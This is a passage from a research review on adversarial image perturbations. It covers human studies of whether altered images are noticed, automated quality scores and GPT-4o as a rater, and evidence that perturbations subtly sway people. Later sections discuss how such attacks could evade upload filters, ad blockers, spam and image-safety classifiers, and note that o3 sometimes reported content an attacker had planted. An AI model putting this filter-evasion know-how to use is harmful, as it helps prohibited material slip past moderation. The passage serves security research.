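The 4.2% probably understates how well people can detect the less obvious patch. Half of the pairs contained a glaring patch, which may have taught people to look for glaring patches and to answer "both clean" when they saw none. Someone forced to choose left or right would get about half of the pairs right by luck, so 4.2% mainly shows that people didn't suspect anything, not that they would fail if they had to choose. Even so, the gap between the two patches is far too large for this to explain, and the glaring patch was the one with the smaller budget.

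### Rating one picture at a time

Unrestricted attacks don't limit how much they change an image's pixels, so any claim that the changes are imperceptible has to be tested on people. Fazlija and colleagues found that many papers on these attacks either never checked image quality or relied on automated scores, and that the existing human studies were too weak statistically. They built SCOOTER, a standard procedure for testing attacks with human viewers, and used it on six attacks.

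Their definition of imperceptibility compares ratings. If R(x) is the rating a person gives an image for how real it looks, with x standing for originals and x′ for altered images, the attack is imperceptible within a tolerance Δ if

| E[R(x′)] − E[R(x)] | ≤ Δ

where E is the average over images and people. The definition compares altered pictures with real ones in general, and not each picture with its own original. A blue car that has turned red can therefore pass, provided that the red car looks natural. This is closer to the position of someone who meets a picture online and has never seen the original.

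The participants came from Prolific. They had to pass a colour-vision test, since several of the attacks change colours, and then find the altered picture in at least five of six practice pairs. They knew what the study was about, because it was titled "How good are you at detecting modified images?" and the instructions showed examples of filters, recolouring, noise and sharpened edges.

Each person then rated 50 real photographs and 50 images altered by one of the attacks, one at a time and in random order. The scale ran from −2 ("definitely modified") through 0 ("unsure") to +2 ("definitely real"). Viewing time was not fixed, and the typical participant spent about six seconds on each image. Six more images were used to check that people were paying attention, and anyone who failed two was excluded. This left 346 people and 34,600 ratings.

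Three of the attacks change colours. SemanticAdv shifts the hue and saturation of the whole picture, while cAdv and Natural Color Fool (NCF) recolour parts of it. The other three, DiffAttack, AdvPP and ACA, use diffusion models. The table lists the six attacks from the smallest gap between real and altered images to the largest.

| Attack | Success against the classifier | Mean rating, altered | Mean rating, real | Gap |
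|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |
| SemanticAdv | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| NCF | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |

For every attack, the images' average rating was below zero, on the "modified" side of the scale. NCF often tinted the whole picture in strong, unrealistic colours. DiffAttack left surfaces unnaturally smooth and damaged any writing in the picture. ACA in effect produced a new picture that only vaguely resembled the original. People didn't need to look for long to see these changes, and those who finished faster tended to do better.

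AdvPP was the subtlest of the six attacks, sharpening edges slightly and distorting parts of the background. A subtle attack makes people miss more altered images and also trust real photographs less. Every experiment drew its real photographs from the same set, but their average rating fell from around 0.9 or 1.0 in most of the experiments to 0.59 when AdvPP's images were mixed in. Participants in that experiment also took nearly 24 minutes on average, compared with 18 or 19 in the first four.

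The figures from Fazlija and colleagues suggest that more successful attacks tend to be easier to see, although the researchers write that success rate doesn't correlate with imperceptibility. They later tested a seventh attack, designed to transfer between models, which fooled the classifier on only 3.6% of images and had a gap of 1.01. Across all seven attacks, the rank correlation between success and visibility is about 0.8, where 1 would mean the two rankings were identical. Seven attacks are too few to establish a rule, but nothing in the results suggests that an attack on this classifier can be both reliable and hard to see.

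### Why finding no difference proves little

An ordinary significance test assumes that two averages are equal and checks whether the data are inconsistent with that assumption. Failing to find a significant difference therefore doesn't show that an attack is imperceptible. Suppose an attack's inventor tests a few pictures on ten people and finds a gap of 0.3 points, with a margin of error of 0.5 either way. The true gap could be anywhere from −0.2 to 0.8. The test finds no significant difference because that range includes zero, but the range also includes 0.8, a gap that would be easy to notice. Smaller studies produce wider ranges, which make it easier to "find no difference", so a researcher who wants that result is rewarded for testing fewer people.

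An equivalence test assumes that the gap is larger than some tolerance unless the data rule this out, so the inventor of an attack has to show that the gap is small. Fazlija and colleagues set the tolerance at 0.2 points and used a procedure called two one-sided tests. One test has to rule out a gap above 0.2, where real pictures look more real than altered ones, and the other has to rule out a gap below −0.2, where altered pictures look more real. At the usual 5% level, an attack passes both only if the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely between −0.2 and 0.2.

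The inventor's small study would fail, because most of its range lies outside those limits. A large study that found a gap of 0.1, give or take 0.05, would pass. An ordinary test on the same data would find a significant difference, and both results would be correct, because the difference would be real but too small to matter. If the 500 choices behind the AdvGAN result were independent, the same kind of test would support the claim that people pick the altered image between 45% and 55% of the time, but not the narrower claim of 47% to 53%.

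Fazlija and colleagues based the tolerance on how much groups of raters differed in rating real photographs. For each attack, they drew 50 million random groups of 50 participants from their first three experiments and recorded each group's average rating. In the experiment with the widest spread, the averages ran from 0.75 to 1.11, or a little under 0.2 either side of the overall mean, which is about the size of the tolerance. The tolerance isn't a measured threshold of human vision, and another researcher could defend a different number.

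None of the seven attacks passed the equivalence test. The failures weren't caused by too small a study, which can fail the test even when no difference exists. The tests that had to rule out a gap above 0.2 gave p-values of almost 1, which means that the data lay far above that limit. Even AdvPP's gap was more than five times the tolerance, so any reasonable tolerance would have given the same result.

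### Automated scores and automated raters

Human studies are expensive. Fazlija and colleagues put the cost of testing one attack at about £215, so software that could replace these studies would be useful. They first tried eight common measures of image quality. They ranked the six attacks on each measure, from 5 points for the best to 0 for the worst, and added up the points, for a maximum of 40.

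They also computed how well individual measures tracked the human ratings picture by picture. TOPIQ, a neural network that compares an altered image with its original, was the most consistent. Finally, they had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rate every picture from −2 to +2, using instructions adapted from the ones given to people. The table again lists the attacks from least to most visible to people.

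| Attack | Combined automated score | TOPIQ's correlation with human ratings | Images GPT-4o rated as modified |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | 17 | 0.10 | 29.5% |
| ACA | 11 | 0.14 | 61.4% |
| SemanticAdv | 21 | 0.46 | 89.1% |
| DiffAttack | 21 | 0.27 | 88.7% |
| cAdv | 19 | −0.06 | 90.2% |
| NCF | 31 | 0.13 | 94.7% |

The combined score was best for NCF, whose garish colours people spotted most easily, and worst for AdvPP and ACA, which people found hardest to spot. Part of this reversal may be due to the number of images scored. Several of the eight measures compare whole sets of images, and one of them, the Fréchet distance, tends to be worse for small sets. NCF fooled the classifier on about 2,700 pictures and AdvPP on only 241, so NCF had an advantage unrelated to how its pictures look.

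The picture-by-picture comparison avoids that problem, but the match is still poor. A correlation of 1 would mean that TOPIQ ranked the pictures exactly as people did, and its best result was 0.46. None of the 15 measures tested this way worked for all six attacks. Noise in the human ratings might explain the poor match in some cases, since NCF's pictures had fewer than two ratings each on average. But it doesn't explain TOPIQ's correlation of only 0.10 for AdvPP, whose pictures had about ten ratings each.

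These 15 measures also compare the altered picture with its original, which the raters generally didn't have beside them. Turning a blue car red is a huge change by such a measure but may look natural to a person. Automated scores can agree with people better on easier comparisons. In Dutta and Zhang's experiment, two standard similarity measures gave a better score to the patch that people missed than to the one they found.

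GPT-4o detected 89% to 95% of the images from each of four attacks and gave 95.8% of the real photographs a positive rating. It did badly on the two attacks that people also found hardest. Its average rating for AdvPP's images was 0.50, on the real side of the scale, while people's was −0.52.

Part of that failure comes from where the line between "real" and "modified" is drawn. GPT-4o was much more inclined than people to rate images as real, and it gave real photographs an average of 1.81. The gap between its averages for real and AdvPP images was 1.31 points, slightly more than the human gap of 1.11. A stricter cut-off that treated any rating short of "definitely real" as suspicious might have caught many more of these images, but with more false alarms.

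At $0.0017 per picture, such a model is a cheap way to weed out obvious failures before paying for a human study, but it can't show that an attack is imperceptible. GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones may do better at this task. However, detecting something odd doesn't always change a model's answer. Zhao and colleagues report that the output of OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons about images before answering, sometimes mentioned suspicious artefacts in a picture but still described the content the attacker had planted.

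### Why the results differ so much

In the AdvGAN study, people couldn't tell which image was more realistic, but in SCOOTER they could detect every attack. The difference is probably due mainly to the classifier under attack. SCOOTER used a ResNet-50 that had been adversarially trained to resist changes of up to 4/255, and fooling such a classifier usually takes larger changes. It also used photographs that this classifier labelled correctly with the highest confidence, which presumably made the changes even harder to hide.

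In Redgrave and Czajka's tests on bird classifiers, whether people could see a successful attack depended heavily on the classifier. An ordinary ResNet-50 labelled 73.7% of clean photographs correctly, but only 0.15% after changes of 1/255, which people almost always missed. A ResNet-50 with standard adversarial training labelled only 34.6% of clean photographs correctly, but it still got 27.8% right after changes of 1/255. The attack needed changes of 8/255 to reduce its accuracy to 4.6%, and people noticed more than four in five of those changes.

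These attacks had full access to the classifiers' weights. With such access, an attacker can fool an undefended classifier with changes that people don't see. If the classifier is defended, or if the attacker has to build the attack on a different classifier, the changes usually have to be larger, and viewers who have been warned tend to notice them. Papers often call changes "imperceptible" even when people can see them.

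Fazlija and colleagues argue that their choice of classifier doesn't explain their results. They tried the altered images on four ordinary classifiers and found that the number of classifiers an image fooled barely correlated with how real it looked to people (between −0.16 and 0.08). But all of those images were made to fool the hardened ResNet-50, so the comparison doesn't show how the same attacks would have looked if they had targeted an ordinary classifier. The sample images in the original papers on NCF and cAdv look less garish, which Fazlija and colleagues attribute either to favourable selection or to the weaker classifiers those papers targeted.

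### When altered images are rare

Altered images were common in all of these experiments. They made up half of the rated pictures in SCOOTER, four in five in the bird survey, and one in every pair in the others. Most participants also knew they were looking for alterations. On a real website, nearly all uploads are genuine, so a reviewer's suspicion is more likely to be a false alarm.

Suppose that 1 upload in 1,000 is adversarial, and that reviewers catch 42% of these but also flag 20% of genuine pictures by mistake. All three numbers are assumptions, but the 20% is plausible. People in SCOOTER gave real photographs an average rating of 0.87 with a standard deviation of 1.3, which is consistent with about a fifth of the ratings falling on the "modified" side.

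Out of 100,000 uploads, 100 are adversarial, and the reviewers catch 42 of them. They also flag 20% of the 99,900 genuine pictures, or 19,980. Only 42 of their 20,022 flags are right, or about 1 in 480. If they flagged pictures at the same rates in a test like the bird survey, 89% of their flags would be right, because four in five pictures there are altered.

Reducing false alarms helps more than catching more adversarial uploads. If the reviewers caught 80% of adversarial uploads, 1 flag in 251 would be right. GPT-4o failed to give a positive rating to 4.2% of real photographs. A reviewer with that false-alarm rate who still caught only 42% of adversarial uploads would be right about once in 100 flags. For half of the flags to be right at that detection rate, the reviewers could wrongly flag no more than about 1 genuine picture in 2,400.

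## Do unnoticed changes influence human judgement?

People who don't notice an alteration may still be biased slightly towards the label the attacker chose. The visible content of a photograph usually outweighs any such bias, so to detect it, researchers have either shown images so briefly that people make mistakes or asked questions that the visible content can't answer.

### A glimpse of an altered photograph

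Elsayed and colleagues briefly showed 38 participants each photograph, then had them choose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog" or "spider" and "snake". The researchers had designed the perturbations to fool ten networks at once and added a layer that blurs images roughly as the eye does. They wanted changes that didn't depend on one network's quirks or on details too fine for people to see.

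Participants made more mistakes on altered photographs than on clean ones, but any noise makes a picture harder to recognise at a glance. To control for this, Elsayed and colleagues also tested photographs with the perturbation turned upside down, which kept its size and texture but misaligned it with the picture. On two networks not used to make the perturbations, the attack succeeded 57% to 89% of the time, while the upside-down versions changed fewer than 1.5% of the labels. People also made more mistakes when the perturbation was the right way up, by an estimated 4 to 9 percentage points according to a reanalysis by Veerabadran and colleagues.

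This control doesn't exclude every kind of degradation. A perturbation made for a particular cat may hide its ears, while the upside-down version may cover the floor instead. The condition in which both labels are wrong is more convincing, because making an aeroplane harder to recognise gives people no reason to choose "dog" over "cat". People still chose the intended label more than half the time for all three pairs of classes, so the perturbation had steered them towards a class, not merely degraded the image. But the perturbation budget in this condition was 40 steps out of 255, so people could probably see that something was wrong with the image.

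Elsayed and colleagues thought that the effect depended on the time limit, mainly because the altered animals still looked like the right animals when viewed for longer. Veerabadran and colleagues later repeated the cat-and-dog test without a time limit on about 50 people. The error rate was 13.5% when the perturbation was upright and 8.9% when it was upside down, so some effect remained. But this version had no condition with two wrong labels, and the extra errors may have occurred because the animals' ears were hidden.

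Elsayed and colleagues also hoped that brief viewing would make human vision more like a network's. It leaves the brain little time to send signals from later stages of vision back to earlier ones, which the networks in the experiment can't do. Klein, Brendel and Wichmann (2026), in *Behavioral differences between humans and machines arise early in visual processing*, compared which images are difficult for people and for networks. They trace the differences to early processing, so cutting the later stages short may not bring people as close to a network as Elsayed and colleagues hoped.

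### Two versions of the same picture

Veerabadran and colleagues used smaller perturbations and set no time limit. They showed people two altered versions of one photograph side by side and asked a question such as "Which image looks more cat-like?" Both versions show the same thing, so the visible content gives no reason to choose one over the other. Each pixel value could change by at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps out of 255. The researchers ran three experiments, each with nearly 400 participants, because each way of pairing the images leaves a different alternative explanation open.

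In one experiment, people were asked about a class that the photograph already showed. For example, they might see two versions of the same cat photograph, one altered to make networks more confident that it showed a cat and the other to make them less confident, and be asked which looked more like a cat. This question is easy to understand, so confusion about the task can't explain the answers. But the perturbations may have sharpened the cat in one version and blurred it in the other, which would make the sharper one look more like a cat.

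Another experiment avoided that problem by using two perturbations with the same strength and texture. One version of a photograph that didn't show a cat carried a perturbation towards "cat", and the other carried the same perturbation flipped from left to right. A pattern can still stand out more in one position than in another, so people might have picked whichever version looked more distorted. A follow-up test found that the unflipped versions did look more distorted, but that this didn't account for people's choices.

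The most convincing experiment used two versions of the same photograph, each altered towards a different class. For example, one version of an omelette photograph might be altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". People were asked to choose the more cat-like version in some blocks of trials and the more truck-like one in others. Someone who always picked the sharper or more distorted omelette would give the same answer to both questions, and so would agree with the perturbation exactly half of the time. However, the question is nonsensical, and people may have interpreted it in different ways.

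People followed the perturbation more often than chance in all three experiments. Averaged over the four budgets, they did so on roughly 54% of trials in the cat-versus-cat experiment and 56% in the other two. The effect grew with the budget, but even a budget of 2 steps out of 255 produced it reliably. In the cat-or-truck experiment, people followed the 2-step perturbation on 52% of trials, while a network not used to make the perturbations followed it on 85.3%.

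If people guess whenever the perturbation doesn't decide their choice, then it decides 4% of choices, since 4% plus half of the remaining 96% is 52%. The same calculation gives about 71% for the network. Each participant judged 96 pairs, or about 24 at each budget, so a typical person chose in the predicted direction about 0.5 more times at the 2-step budget than someone flipping a coin would. That difference is too small to detect in one person, but over 389 people and some 9,300 choices it adds up to almost 190 extra choices in the predicted direction, too many to attribute to luck.

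The effect was spread fairly evenly over the images, so a few unusual pictures don't explain it. People did not respond more to the most conspicuous perturbations, such as a texture added to a plain sky. Images that swayed a network more also tended to sway people more, but the correlation was weak (rank correlations of 0.13 to 0.29).

Veerabadran and colleagues then compared perturbations made with convolutional networks and with vision transformers. The convolutional networks' perturbations swayed people on 51.5% of trials and the transformers' on 52.5%, a difference too small to be reliable. When people saw one of each side by side, with a limit of 16 steps, they more often chose the transformer's version as looking more like the target class. The transformer's perturbations tended to follow the edges of objects. Transformers resemble the brain's visual system less than convolutional networks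 do, so the researchers attribute the shared sensitivity to statistical patterns in natural images rather than to a brain-like design.

### A slight preference is not a mistake

The experiment made people choose which of two omelettes was more cat-like, with no option to answer "neither", so their choices don't show that they took the omelette for a cat. When Veerabadran and colleagues showed single altered images and asked what they depicted, people made relatively few errors even at 16 steps out of 255. A successful attack changes the label a network gives an image, but people keep the same label and acquire only a faint preference, which appears when nothing else can decide the answer.

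Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, distinguish between looking like something and looking to be that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone believing it is one. An image classifier can't express the difference because it has to pick the best label on its list. People forced to choose from a list can't express it either, so their answers may resemble a network's even if they don't perceive the image as the network classifies it.

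### Can people predict the machine's wrong answer?

Zhou and Firestone told people that a machine had labelled some pictures in surprising ways and asked them to guess the labels. Many of the pictures were "fooling images", abstract designs or coloured static that a network confidently labels as a familiar object. Others were altered digits, photographs with a patch of noise in one corner, and computer models of objects with a misleading texture. In eight experiments, between 81% and 98% of participants matched the machine's labels more often than expected by chance.

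Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and found this measure misleading because it shows how many people beat chance but not by how much. The table shows Zhou and Firestone's figures alongside the average share of images on which a person and the machine agreed.

| Task | People above chance | Average agreement | Guessing |
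|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling images, machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Fooling images, machine's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Fooling images, 48 labels, "guess the machine's answer" | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Fooling images, 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Coloured static, 8 images to match to a label | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits, 9 options | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
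| Photographs with a noisy patch, 2 labels | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Textured 3D objects, 2 labels | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

The two tasks with 48 labels show most clearly how Zhou and Firestone's scoring can overstate agreement with the machine. Someone guessing at random on 48 images would match the machine about once. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches as agreeing, plus half of those with exactly one. If every participant guessed at random, about 26% would get two or more matches and 37% exactly one, so 45% would be counted as agreeing. None of the 335 actual participants matched the machine on even half of the images.

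Average agreement of 10% is still nearly five times chance, so people did get some information from the images. Dujmović and colleagues traced the above-chance agreement to a minority of the images. A few were easy to recognise, such as a pattern that looks like a chain-link fence, and others shared a colour or shape with the object the machine named. On 21 of the 48 images, agreement was at or below chance.

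They then tested whether people made educated guesses from such clues. One image contained a glowing orange curve, and the network labelled it "volcano" with over 99% confidence. "Volcano" is an easy guess when the other three labels are random, but not when they are "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Over ten images, people chose the network's label 49.8% of the time when the alternatives were random and 28.5% when they were similar, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing.

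The choice of images mattered just as much. For each of ten classes, Dujmović and colleagues took the fooling images that people had rated most and least like the class. People agreed with the network far more often than chance on the most similar images and less often than chance on the least similar, although the network was equally confident about both. The researchers also made new images of coloured static, and people didn't agree with the network above chance on any of them. They then selected images on which at least nine of ten networks agreed. These should have been easier for people if people and networks relied on the same features, but with similar labels as alternatives, agreement again fell slightly below chance.

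Zhou and Firestone had anticipated the objection about easy alternatives, so they also offered the network's second choice. Dujmović and colleagues reply that this label, to which the network gives less than 1% confidence, isn't necessarily the one people would find most tempting. They chose their own alternatives by searching subjectively for labels that would tempt people, which made the task hard, just as random labels had made it easy. But the network had picked its label from 1,000 options, including the tempting ones, and people evidently couldn't. People can often use visible clues to rule out absurd answers, but that is much less than reading the image as the network does.

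The dispute bears only indirectly on unnoticed changes, because nearly all these images look strange at first sight. Zhou and Firestone themselves doubt that anyone could find the gibbon in the famous altered panda picture, even if "gibbon" were one of only two options.

### Perturbations made with robust networks

Changes made with adversarially trained networks, which have learned from adversarial examples to resist them, affect people much more. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used such networks to alter photographs of animals. They showed people each image for 200 milliseconds, with no burst of noise afterwards, and gave them nine categories to choose from, such as "dog", "bird" and "crab".

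With the largest perturbations in the main tests, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original animal. When the perturbation targeted a particular category, people chose that category about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Perturbations of the same size from an ordinary network had almost no effect, and blending in part of a real photograph of the target animal had almost none either. Veerabadran and colleagues did find an effect with ordinary networks, but they asked people to choose between two nearly identical pictures, and the preference decided only a few choices in a hundred. Such a preference would hardly show in a test where people name the animal.

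Gaziv and his co-authors call these perturbations small, but that depends on the measure. They limited each perturbation to an L2 distance of 30. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart, and people can still recognise an object under random noise of size 30. However, a distance of 30 spread evenly over the 150,528 values of an image changes each value by about 20 steps out of 255. Xu and colleagues' volunteers picked out nearly nine in ten altered faces at a lower limit of 16 steps. Gaziv's experiment recorded which animal people reported, not whether they noticed the alteration, but most of them probably could have.

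It is also debatable whether the altered images fooled anyone. If most people who look at an altered picture of a dog see a bird, one could say that the picture now shows a bird. Viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference, so a rushed glance does not explain people's answers. Elsayed and colleagues also noted that once unhurried viewers change their answer, researchers need another way to decide what the image shows.

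### Where people and networks still differ

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo concluded that adversarial training had closed much of the gap between networks and people, although people still needed perturbations about twice as large. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* tested this similarity more strictly. The researchers compared four robust ImageNet classifiers two at a time, using an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which the two disagreed. For example, one classifier might give high probability to "lion" and the other to "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels.

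Each of the four classifiers agreed with people on 48.6% to 51.3% of the images made so that it would disagree with another. The average had to be 50%, because each image had only two possible labels and the two classifiers always chose different ones, so a person always agreed with one of them. However, none did much better than the others, whereas a classifier that categorised images as people do would have reached about 86%. Another 17 robust classifiers, which were not used to make the images, provide a fairer comparison. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. A robust network can therefore find changes that alter what people see even if its boundaries between categories differ from theirs.

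People differ in where they draw the line between one digit and another. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, generated digits that lie on a network's boundary between, for example, a 3 and a 7, and collected 116,715 judgements of them from 246 people. They then tuned a network to each person's answers and used pairs of these networks to generate digits meant to make two particular people disagree. This worked better than chance. But the digits are visibly ambiguous, like bad handwriting, and contain no hidden signal.

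Conversely, an image can change so much that people no longer recognise it while the network's answer stays the same. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, produced such images by reversing the usual attack. This attack keeps the change above a minimum size and adjusts the image so that the classifier remains confident of the correct label. On CIFAR-10, the classifier stayed 100% accurate while the objects turned into coloured noise.

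Five people judged a sample of these images. They recognised 85% of the clean pictures, which are tiny and sometimes hard to make out, and 63% and 37% of those with moderately large changes. At the largest size they mostly answered "cannot tell" and got about 8% right, which is only one of 12 judgements. For larger samples, Borji used other networks in place of people, which is questionable because the two can behave very differently. Random noise of the same size made the pictures about equally unrecognisable to the five participants, so the striking result is the classifier's confidence rather than the people's failure.

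### Outside the laboratory

Elsayed et al. and Veerabadran et al. both raise the possibility that someone could alter a politician's photograph to make the person seem more or less trustworthy, but neither team tested this. They targeted categories such as "cat" and "bottle", for which trained classifiers exist, and it is unknown whether the method would work for an impression such as trustworthiness.

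The small perturbations also worked under conditions unlike ordinary viewing. Participants compared two versions of a picture, concentrated on one question and had no other basis for an answer, whereas a voter or shopper sees one version and usually has other reasons to choose. Veerabadran and colleagues warn that even a weak effect on individuals could be reliable across a population. If a million people made the forced choice with a perturbation of 2 steps out of 255, about 20,000 more than expected would pick the intended image, but that estimate can't be applied to people glancing at a single photograph.

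The experiment closest to natural viewing so far used monkeys. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, recorded from a part of the macaque brain that helps recognise objects. They used a network to design image changes that would raise activity at one recording site without affecting the others. At one site, ordinary photographs produced 54 to 294 electrical pulses per second, while the altered versions produced an average of 514. The researchers judged the changes nearly imperceptible by eye.

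The method still worked, though less cleanly, when the researchers showed a series of crops from one scene in quick succession to imitate a wandering gaze. It needed a new perturbation for every image because their model predicted that no fixed pattern would have a consistent effect. They measured neurons but not what the monkeys took the pictures to be. There is even less evidence for people. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) used computer models fitted to human brain scans to test changes too small to notice, and describes their effect on real brain responses as unknown.

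The experiments with people also provide little evidence about trained attacking networks. The teams led by Elsayed, Veerabadran and Gaziv all calculated a separate perturbation for each image, either against several networks at once or against a robust one. When Elsayed's team used fewer networks to alter the same cat image, they thought the result looked less like a dog. An attacking network trained against one ordinary classifier would probably sway people even less, but none of these studies tested this.

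## What this means for automated content filters

Platforms that accept public uploads use classifiers to decide which images to block. An attacking network could in principle learn to alter prohibited images so that they get past these classifiers. But the classifier is only one part of a filter, and someone trying to post a prohibited picture has different needs from a researcher trying to make a network mislabel a panda as a gibbon.

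### The route an upload takes

Filters differ, and few platforms publish details of how theirs work. A typical filter compares each upload with known images, scores it with a classifier, applies a threshold to the score, and sends doubtful cases to a person.

The software computes a short code called a hash from the upload and looks for it in a list of hashes of banned images. An ordinary cryptographic hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so any edit defeats it, whether or not a neural network made it. A perceptual hash stays nearly the same after small changes. *AdVersarial* (Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple kind called average hashing, which shrinks the image to a small fixed size and records whether each remaining pixel is brighter than the average. Two images match if only a few of these results differ.

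Suppose the hash shrinks a 224-by-224 image to 8 by 8. Each remaining pixel is then the average of 28 × 28 = 784 original ones. A perturbation that raises some of those 784 values and lowers others mostly cancels out. Even if it pushed them all the same way, their average would move by no more than the perturbation budget, so only blocks already close to the image's average brightness could cross that average. An attacking network trained to fool a classifier is therefore unlikely to disrupt the match by accident. An attacker who targets the hash itself can do better, and Tramèr and colleagues fooled average hashing with a different kind of invisible change. A more basic limit of matching is that it can't recognise a picture that nobody has banned yet.

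An attacking network would naturally target the classifier, and how far it has to move the score depends on the filter's thresholds. Suppose a platform automatically blocks images that score 0.9 or more, sends those between 0.5 and 0.9 to a reviewer, and publishes the rest. Under the usual logistic formula, a prohibited image with a score of 0.95 has a logit of about 2.9. A perturbation that lowers the logit by about 0.75 only moves the image from the automatic block to the review queue. To avoid review as well, it has to lower the logit by about 2.9. The platform could raise that to about 5.1 by starting review at 0.1 instead of 0.5, but reviewers would then have to look at many more harmless pictures.

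A small perturbation has little effect on human review. Reviewers only have to recognise what the picture shows, even if they don't notice the alteration, and people usually still name the object correctly at the perturbation sizes common in this research. But an image that scores below the filter's threshold goes straight online, and nobody at the platform may look at it unless a user reports it.

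*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) describes Facebook's spam filter, which has four layers that each combine machine learning with other methods. The early layers stop attacks made at scale, such as mass querying. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. The verdict draws on several layers and takes time to arrive, so a spammer may not learn which layer caught the message, or even that machine learning was involved. This makes it hard to train a copy of the filter from its verdicts, as Xiao and colleagues did with their target classifiers.

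### What an attacker needs from a filter

A filter that only allows or blocks images can be wrong about each image in only one way, so an uploader gains nothing by making it mistake one kind of prohibited image for another. Attackers also usually lack the filter's weights, and attacks developed on a surrogate model transfer much less well when its architecture or training data differs from the target's.

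In other ways the attacker's task is easier. The picture only has to stay recognisable to its intended audience, so the attacker can change it far more than a limit of 4 or 16 steps out of 255 allows. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) lists the assumption that changes must be imperceptible as one of the main differences between research and real attacks. A spammer who doesn't mind which picture gets through can also try several, though this doesn't help someone trying to spread one particular photograph.

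Making the changes invisible matters mainly when someone checks for tampering. A platform might remove images that show signs of manipulation, or a buyer might reject a picture that looks damaged. A visible pattern also gives the platform something to search for once it has caught a few examples. But an offender who only needs viewers to understand the picture gains little from the extra work of hiding the changes.

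An attacker can also exploit the opposite error, in which the filter blocks a harmless image. Someone could alter an innocent picture, wait for others to share it, and get their posts removed. Or they could flood the review queue with such pictures, leaving reviewers less time for other images. In both cases the alteration must be hard to see, so that the people who share the picture don't suspect anything. A reviewer can undo a wrongful block, but only after a delay, and only if the platform reviews blocked images or lets users appeal.

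### Ad blockers

Tramèr and colleagues studied perceptual ad blockers, which run in a person's browser and recognise advertisements by how they look. Invisible changes do make sense against this kind of filter. A website can't cover its advertisements in noise, because it wants visitors to read them and not notice that anything has changed. An advertising network also can't keep making new advertisements until one happens to get through.

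The researchers attacked seven visual detectors, including average hashing, a text reader and several neural networks. The evasion attacks succeeded 95% to 100% of the time, and most of those against neural networks changed pixel values by only 2 to 4 steps out of 255. One attack used a universal perturbation, a pattern built from 200 screenshots of news websites and laid over a whole page as a nearly transparent layer. It hid every advertisement in the 20 test screenshots from the detector. The publisher could use the same pattern on every page and didn't need to know which advertisements would appear.

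Attacks also caused false alarms. A harmless strip at the foot of the page triggered the detector on 19 of the 20 test pages, which would let a publisher detect that a visitor was using an ad blocker. In another demonstration, one Facebook user's altered image made the detector mark a different user's harmless post as an advertisement and block it. This worked because the detector takes the whole page as its input, so pixels in one place can affect how it classifies another. A filter that scores each upload separately doesn't have that weakness, but one that scores screenshots or collages might.

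These success rates probably overstate the danger to an ordinary upload filter. An ad blocker runs on the user's own computer, so an attacker can copy it, read its weights and prepare the attack at leisure. It also has to decide almost immediately. A platform can keep its classifier on its own servers and take longer over doubtful images. The test set was also small, with 30 advertisements in the full-page screenshots, and the researchers trained their own imitation of the main commercial system because its makers had not released it.

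### Image spam

Spammers began putting their messages in pictures to get around filters that read text. In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations and Image Spam Classifiers*, Phung and Stamp (2021) attacked four small laboratory classifiers, made by training two network designs on each of two sets of images. They built the perturbations on versions of the same networks that accepted larger pictures, then tested them on the original classifiers.

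A universal perturbation suits spam well because the sender can reuse it. It took about four seconds per image, compared with more than four minutes for Carlini and Wagner's attack. But its effect varied widely between classifiers. Accuracy after the attack was 98.7% and 94.3% for the two classifiers with the simpler, fully connected design, and 49.9% and 8.4% for the two convolutional networks. Phung and Stamp then blended in features from ordinary pictures, which gave accuracies of 72.2%, 78.7%, 50.4% and 23.7%, in the same order. The combined attack was more consistent but less effective on the classifier that had been most vulnerable.

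A spammer who couldn't test against the real filter wouldn't know which of these results to expect. The attackers here also had surrogates nearly identical to their targets, an advantage that outsiders lack. Phung and Stamp knew of no spammers who used such perturbations, but thought it inevitable that some would. Spammers were already using an easier method against software that read the text in images, putting a light background of random marks behind the words.

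### Image-safety classifiers

In *UnsafeBench*, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested classifiers that developers use to screen images. They collected 10,146 images, some from the web and some made by AI. Three of the researchers labelled each one safe or unsafe in 11 categories such as violence, hate and self-harm, and they agreed only moderately. It is harder to judge whether a picture is hateful than whether it shows a cat, so some of a classifier's "errors" are disagreements about what counts as unsafe.

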